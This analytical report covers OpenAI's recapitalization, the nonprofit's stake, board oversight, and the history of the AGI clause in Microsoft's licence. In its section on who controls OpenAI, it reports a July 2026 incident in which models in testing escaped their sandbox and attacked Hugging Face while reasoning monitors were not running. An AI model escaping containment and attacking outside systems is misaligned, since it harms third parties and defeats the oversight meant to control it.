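| Lifetime profits | New terms (26%) | Old terms, claims of $100 billion | Old terms, claims of $272 billion | Old terms, claims of $1 trillion |
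|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 130 | 400 | 228 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 260 | 900 | 728 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 1,300 | 4,900 | 4,728 | 4,000 |

This is only an illustration, because OpenAI has never disclosed the total of the capped claims. It also leaves out timing, which favours the new terms because the nonprofit can sell shares now but might have waited decades for investors to reach their caps. Future share issues favour the old terms, since they can shrink the nonprofit's 26% stake.

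OpenAI argued that ordinary shares would attract more capital and so make the company more valuable. In the model, with claims of $272 billion, OpenAI would have to earn $2.8 trillion under the new structure for the nonprofit to receive as much as it would have from $1 trillion under the old one.

The model also omits the nonprofit's warrant, a right to receive more shares later. OpenAI says the nonprofit will get "significant additional equity" if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, and that the amount grows with the price. A tenfold rise would value the company at around $5 trillion, before counting new shares. The warrant restores part of the nonprofit's old claim on the returns from extreme success, but OpenAI has not said how much. Not For Private Gain worried that the warrant also rewards the nonprofit for favouring speed, which could bias the SSC's decisions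 about releases.

### The dispute over fair payment

Critics disagree with OpenAI about whether 26% and a warrant were a fair price. In a post on the restructuring, thezvi put the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and possibly more than $500 billion. Using Levine's total for the caps and the company's value as *V*, the model gives a loss of about $98 billion at the October 2025 valuation and $250 billion at a valuation of about $705 billion. The higher estimates are still possible because the nonprofit's old claim was worth more than a simple subtraction gives, since its value could rise without limit but never fall below zero.

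In May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers had written to Bonta in response to a petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, who wanted the charity's assets properly valued and transferred to independent charities. The lawyers replied that OpenAI was not selling or converting the nonprofit, so a valuation based on a change of control was irrelevant. They said the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its stakes in the capped-profit company, and that nobody had diverted those to private use. They added that the nonprofit had transferred its earlier assets in 2019 at a fair price, based on an independent valuation.

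That answers the charge that OpenAI had already taken the charity's assets, but it was written five months before the final terms. It also counts the nonprofit's right to the leftover profits among those assets. The critics dispute whether the nonprofit got enough for that right.

Jennings's office hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the deal, and fair financial treatment of the nonprofit was one of her three stated concerns. OpenAI's board also had independent financial advisers. Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, understate this scrutiny when they write that no independent appraiser confirmed the price. But Jennings did not say in her announcement what Moelis concluded, and Bonta's agreement treats the fairness of the deal as something OpenAI had represented to him. Outsiders cannot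 check the price without knowing the caps and the warrant's terms.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk challenged the whole move from charity to business. He claimed that his early donations had created a charitable trust, and that OpenAI's leaders breached it by using the charity's work for private gain. OpenAI denied this and called Musk a competitor who would profit if OpenAI failed. In April 2025 Bonta's office refused to let Musk sue as a relator, a private person who brings a case in the state's name.

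The verdict in May 2026 was that Musk had brought his claims too late. It did not decide whether a trust existed or whether OpenAI had broken it, so it is no evidence that the recapitalization was fair or unfair. On appeal, Musk would have to overturn the finding on timing before a court could consider the questions about the trust. In his agreement with OpenAI, Bonta reserved all his rights, so he can still act if he finds that the nonprofit has neglected its mission.

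The trial produced the best evidence so far that the SSC uses its powers. Kolter testified that it had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed other releases, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony, like the firing of Altman, counts against a sweeping claim that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen made when OpenAI restructured. Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

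### Who controls OpenAI now

In November 2026 the nonprofit's board consisted of Altman and ten directors whom OpenAI calls independent. Six of the ten came from the board rebuilt after the crisis, and the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi had also joined before the recapitalization. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined in July 2026. Both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

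The newest member is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI. He announced in September, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), that he would also serve on the SSC. He sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He wrote that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify.

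Almost all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the PBC's board, so in practice they supervise themselves. The attorneys general required a second director, in addition to Kolter, to serve only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026. In early November, OpenAI's structure page still described this as a future step. Christiano may be that director, since he mentions only the nonprofit's board in his statement, but the page lists Kolter as the only nonprofit director who isn't on the PBC's board. California's agreement also requires a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in 2025.

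Ten months after the recapitalization, Not For Private Gain assessed OpenAI's compliance with each of the 20 conditions. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance on eight more, mostly because outsiders could not check. It considered three potentially breached: the rule that only the mission may guide safety decisions, the resources owed to the nonprofit, and the independence of the PBC's board. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

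The concern about safety came largely from an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping the tests was unnecessary. Software that monitors the models' reasoning was not running on those tests.

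It is not publicly known whether the SSC had heard about the earlier warning signs. Its clearest power is to stop a release, but this harm came from models still in testing. Its remit also covers development, so it could have stepped in, but only if somebody had told it. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help its part-time directors oversee the PBC.

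Taylor testified that the PBC "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The nonprofit has started slowly in that role. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. It has promised $25 billion, without a timetable, for health and for making society more resilient to AI. In March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about 0.5% of a stake that Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion. A private foundation would have to pay out 5%, or about $10 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation and, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes, has no minimum payout. The foundation could sell ordinary shares to pay for more grants and still appoint the PBC's directors, because that power comes with the Class N shares.

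A stock market listing would bring in many more shareholders with an interest in profit. OpenAI has filed confidentially for one, according to *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic*, though by mid-September Fortune was reporting a longer wait as fears about AI safety grew. EyesOnOpenAI has asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to pause the listing, or attach conditions to it, until OpenAI fully discloses the risks of being controlled by a charity. Not For Private Gain, by contrast, wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the SSC's contract will survive the listing.

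In response to a public records request, Bonta's office told EyesOnOpenAI in 2026 that it had an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. Aguilar and Bracy, who reported this in July, do not say what the investigation concerns. Agencies often cite open investigations when they withhold documents, so the reply is weak evidence that California is preparing to act.

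## The AGI exclusion in Microsoft's licence, 2019 to 2026

The attorneys general of California and Delaware got OpenAI to keep parts of several promises from its 2023 page, but not the promise about AGI. On the day OpenAI completed its recapitalization, Microsoft gained rights to post-AGI models, which its earlier contracts had excluded. Six months later, the two companies also stopped making OpenAI's payments to Microsoft depend on AGI.

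### What the 2019 contract left out

OpenAI announced its partnership with Microsoft on 22 July 2019. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it needed money for computing power, and that building a product, the obvious way to earn it, would have meant changing its focus. OpenAI planned instead to "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

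Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, so Microsoft could make money from everything that came before it, while the nonprofit would decide what to do with AGI, including whether to sell it. Without the exclusion, Microsoft could have put AGI into its own products whatever the nonprofit decided. The early agreements gave Microsoft no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI, according to Piedmont Exedra's account of Satya Nadella's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026.

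The 36-page contract from 2019 became public as an exhibit in the same trial. Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a copy of a short item from The Verge, quotes the contract's definition of AGI. It is worded almost the same as the definition in OpenAI's Charter, but the Charter refers to "highly autonomous systems" and the contract to "a highly autonomous system". A collection of specialised programs that could do most jobs between them might therefore meet the Charter's definition, while the contract seems to require one system that can do most of them.

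Accounts differ on what Microsoft would have lost. Willison writes that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would become "null and void". Futurism, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, wrote that Microsoft would lose access to future products. The phrase "pre-AGI technologies" fits Futurism's account better, because it suggests that Microsoft would have kept the older models.

That would have left a gap in the exclusion. Nadella testified that Microsoft received a licence, OpenAI's "know-how" and the right to place 20 of its own full-time employees inside OpenAI. In future it may place one for every ten people OpenAI employs. With the last model before AGI, and staff who had watched OpenAI build it, Microsoft could have tried to develop AGI itself. The contracts seem to have prevented this, since OpenAI announced in October 2025 that Microsoft "can now independently pursue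 AGI".

### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies had added a financial condition for achieving AGI. In the passage Willison quotes, AGI would be achieved "only when" OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. According to documents OpenAI had given investors, this was about $100 billion.

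The words "only when" make $100 billion in profit necessary for AGI but not sufficient, though people often repeat this as though the companies had defined AGI as that profit. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit requirement as an addition to the usual definition, so OpenAI could not have called a hugely profitable but limited chatbot AGI.

As reported, the condition also concerned what a system *could* earn, so OpenAI would not have needed to earn the money first, and a convincing forecast might have been enough. The Decoder suggested that meeting the condition might take many years, because OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. Accepting a forecast would have made the test quicker to meet but much easier to dispute.

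The $100 billion threshold almost certainly came from the profit caps. Microsoft's cap alone was $92 billion, so most of the total would have gone to Microsoft. If the threshold was tied to the caps, it would have risen with their reported annual increases, and OpenAI would have needed a more profitable system each year to meet the same definition of AGI.

The test makes sense as protection for an investor, because it stopped OpenAI from cutting Microsoft off before OpenAI had something valuable enough to pay Microsoft back. But it fits badly with the purpose of the exclusion, which was to let the nonprofit keep a harmful AGI off the market. How much a system could earn is a poor guide to whether selling it would harm people. A model that could help someone design a pathogen might earn very little, and OpenAI would then have had trouble showing that it met the test.

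OpenAI published its structure page about five months after Microsoft's 2023 investment. The page said the board would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, but it didn't mention a profit test. If The Information was right about the 2023 agreement, the board could reach its own view, but at least some of the consequences for Microsoft depended on such a test.

A source also told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with an exclusion for AGI. Nadella's testimony is better evidence, and he said that the 2025 restructuring added the rights to technology after AGI. OpenAI also presented those rights as new in October 2025. The source may have been mistaken or described terms that the companies were still negotiating.

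### Was the exclusion a good idea?

Not For Private Gain treats the exclusion as valuable because it left OpenAI free not to commercialise AGI if that was best for humanity. Microsoft could not be expected to make that choice. Nadella testified that Microsoft's responsibility was to its shareholders and that the company had negotiated the best deal it could get. Excluding AGI was also much easier in 2019, when few investors expected it soon, than it would have been once AGI looked close and Microsoft could see what it was giving up.

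Microsoft came to take the exclusion seriously. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Microsoft was withholding its approval of OpenAI's restructuring because it wanted the AGI clause removed. Microsoft is unlikely to have used its veto this way over a clause it thought would never matter. OpenAI was rumoured to be considering legal action against Microsoft for anti-competitive behaviour.

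One weakness was the definition of AGI, because "most economically valuable work" could mean most jobs, most tasks or most of what the economy pays in wages, and it is unclear whether physical work counts. By 2025 OpenAI no longer expected a sharp boundary. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* quotes the company as writing in March of that year that AGI would arrive as one step in "a series of systems of increasing usefulness". If progress is that gradual, there is no obvious point at which a licence should end, and the date depends on who gets to choose it.

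OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). In a year with revenue of $50 billion, that would be $10 billion. Until April 2026, AGI would have ended these payments, so OpenAI had a reason to declare it early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute the declaration. According to Wall Street Journal sources cited by Futurism, Altman believed OpenAI was close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella was sceptical. Each man's view suited his company, though both may have been sincere.

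OpenAI also had reasons not to declare AGI. It needed Microsoft's approval to restructure and relied on Microsoft's data centres, so a disputed declaration could have hurt it more than it helped. OpenAI had still not made one when it renegotiated the contract in October 2025.

The exclusion's most serious weakness, in hindsight, was that it was only a term in a contract between two companies, which could change it whenever both agreed. Humanity was supposed to benefit from the exclusion but was not a party to the contract. The attorneys general could have demanded that OpenAI keep it, but did not. Not For Private Gain called the loss of the exclusion "poignant", while accepting that nonprofit governance of AGI might be hard to combine with a stock market listing.

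### October 2025: Microsoft gains rights to AGI

The exclusion ended on 28 October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft's rights to its models and products would run through 2032 and cover models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". It did not explain in the announcement what the guardrails were or who would set them.

OpenAI began its list of terms with Microsoft's support for the recapitalization. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. It is impossible to tell from the announcement how much of what OpenAI received was in return for giving up the exclusion. But the timing and the earlier report about Microsoft's veto suggest that OpenAI gave it up at least partly to get its restructuring approved.

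Microsoft also became free to build AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to thresholds on computing power. OpenAI said these were significantly above the size of the systems then used to train leading models, so they probably did little to restrain Microsoft at first.

Under the new agreement, AGI would still end the exclusivity of Microsoft's licence, allowing OpenAI to license its technology to others. Azure would no longer be the only cloud through which developers could connect their software to OpenAI's models. OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's research methods but keep its rights to the models.

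OpenAI could no longer trigger these changes alone, because an independent expert panel had to verify its declaration of AGI. The Decoder objected that the companies had not published a clear definition, the panel's criteria or the names of its members, and that the companies with the most at stake were still making the decision. It also noted that both chief executives seemed sceptical of the concept. In February Nadella had dismissed claims of reaching AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and in August Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term".

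Some of this criticism goes too far. The companies had a definition in their contract, even if they had not published it, and two businesses can sensibly use outside experts to settle a dispute about a vague term. The panel would also have been a better judge than OpenAI's board, provided it was independent. The secrecy is harder to defend, because nobody could check the panel's independence without knowing who was on it or who had chosen its members.

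The panel also protected Microsoft much better than it protected the public. It could reject a premature declaration of AGI, but under the announced terms it had no stated power to step in if OpenAI built AGI without declaring it.

On an earnings call the next day, Nadella said that the revenue share and both kinds of exclusivity would continue "until AGI or through 2030" (Microsoft, 2025), whereas OpenAI had given the 2030 date only for research methods. If Nadella was right, declaring AGI could have ended Microsoft's exclusivity at most about five years early.

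### April 2026: payments no longer depend on AGI

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon, Microsoft's largest rival in cloud computing. According to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026), Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and to distribute OpenAI's Frontier platform for managing teams of AI agents. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but did not sue.

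The same day, OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement with Microsoft saying that none of this affected their agreement. Microsoft's licence was still exclusive, and there was no change to the revenue share, the contractual definition of AGI or the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it.

Two months later, on 27 April, the companies changed the agreement after all. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would become non-exclusive and that OpenAI could offer all its products on any cloud. In exchange for giving up exclusivity, Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of what it earned from reselling OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The table compares the announced terms.

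| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive licence | Until AGI | None |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

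Foley concluded from the wording about technology progress that the AGI condition was gone. Willison read it the same way and noted that The Verge had too. They are clearly right that the condition no longer applied to the payments. AGI could no longer end Microsoft's exclusivity either, because the companies had already ended it.

In October 2025, OpenAI gave up the commitment on its 2023 page that Microsoft would not get AGI. Writers often date the end of the AGI clause to April 2026, when OpenAI gave up a way to stop paying Microsoft early. That later change mattered a great deal to the two companies but did little to alter who would control AGI.

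In return, OpenAI got a limit on its payments, but the companies did not disclose the amount. Unlike money above the old profit cap, any savings from this limit stay with OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit benefits only as one of many shareholders.

### What now governs research methods

The October 2025 agreement treated OpenAI's research separately from its models and products. OpenAI defined research as the confidential methods it uses to develop models and systems. Microsoft's rights to those methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

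OpenAI also counted models "intended for internal deployment or research only" as research. This may have preserved a small part of the original exclusion. If OpenAI built AGI, decided never to release it and had the panel verify it, Microsoft's research rights would end, and its rights to that model might too. That is close to the choice the nonprofit was supposed to have in 2019, so Not For Private Gain's conclusion that the choice has disappeared may be slightly too strong.

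OpenAI's definition of research excluded model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), model architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning models. Microsoft keeps its rights to all of these. But it is unclear whether Microsoft would have to give up the weights, the most important part of any model, if OpenAI used a model only internally. Lockwood, in notes on the agreement, also found the line between research and everything else unclear.

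In April 2026 the companies mentioned neither research methods nor the panel. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its July annual report to investors, describes its rights as covering OpenAI's intellectual property, "including models and infrastructure". That passage has no reference to AGI or research methods, but it is a one-sentence summary and does not rule out other rights.

The October terms for research probably still apply, because the companies called the April deal an amendment, and an amendment normally leaves the other terms in force. If the October terms do apply, the panel could still end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods before 2030. But the companies may have replaced the research terms in April without announcing it, in which case the panel may have nothing left to decide.
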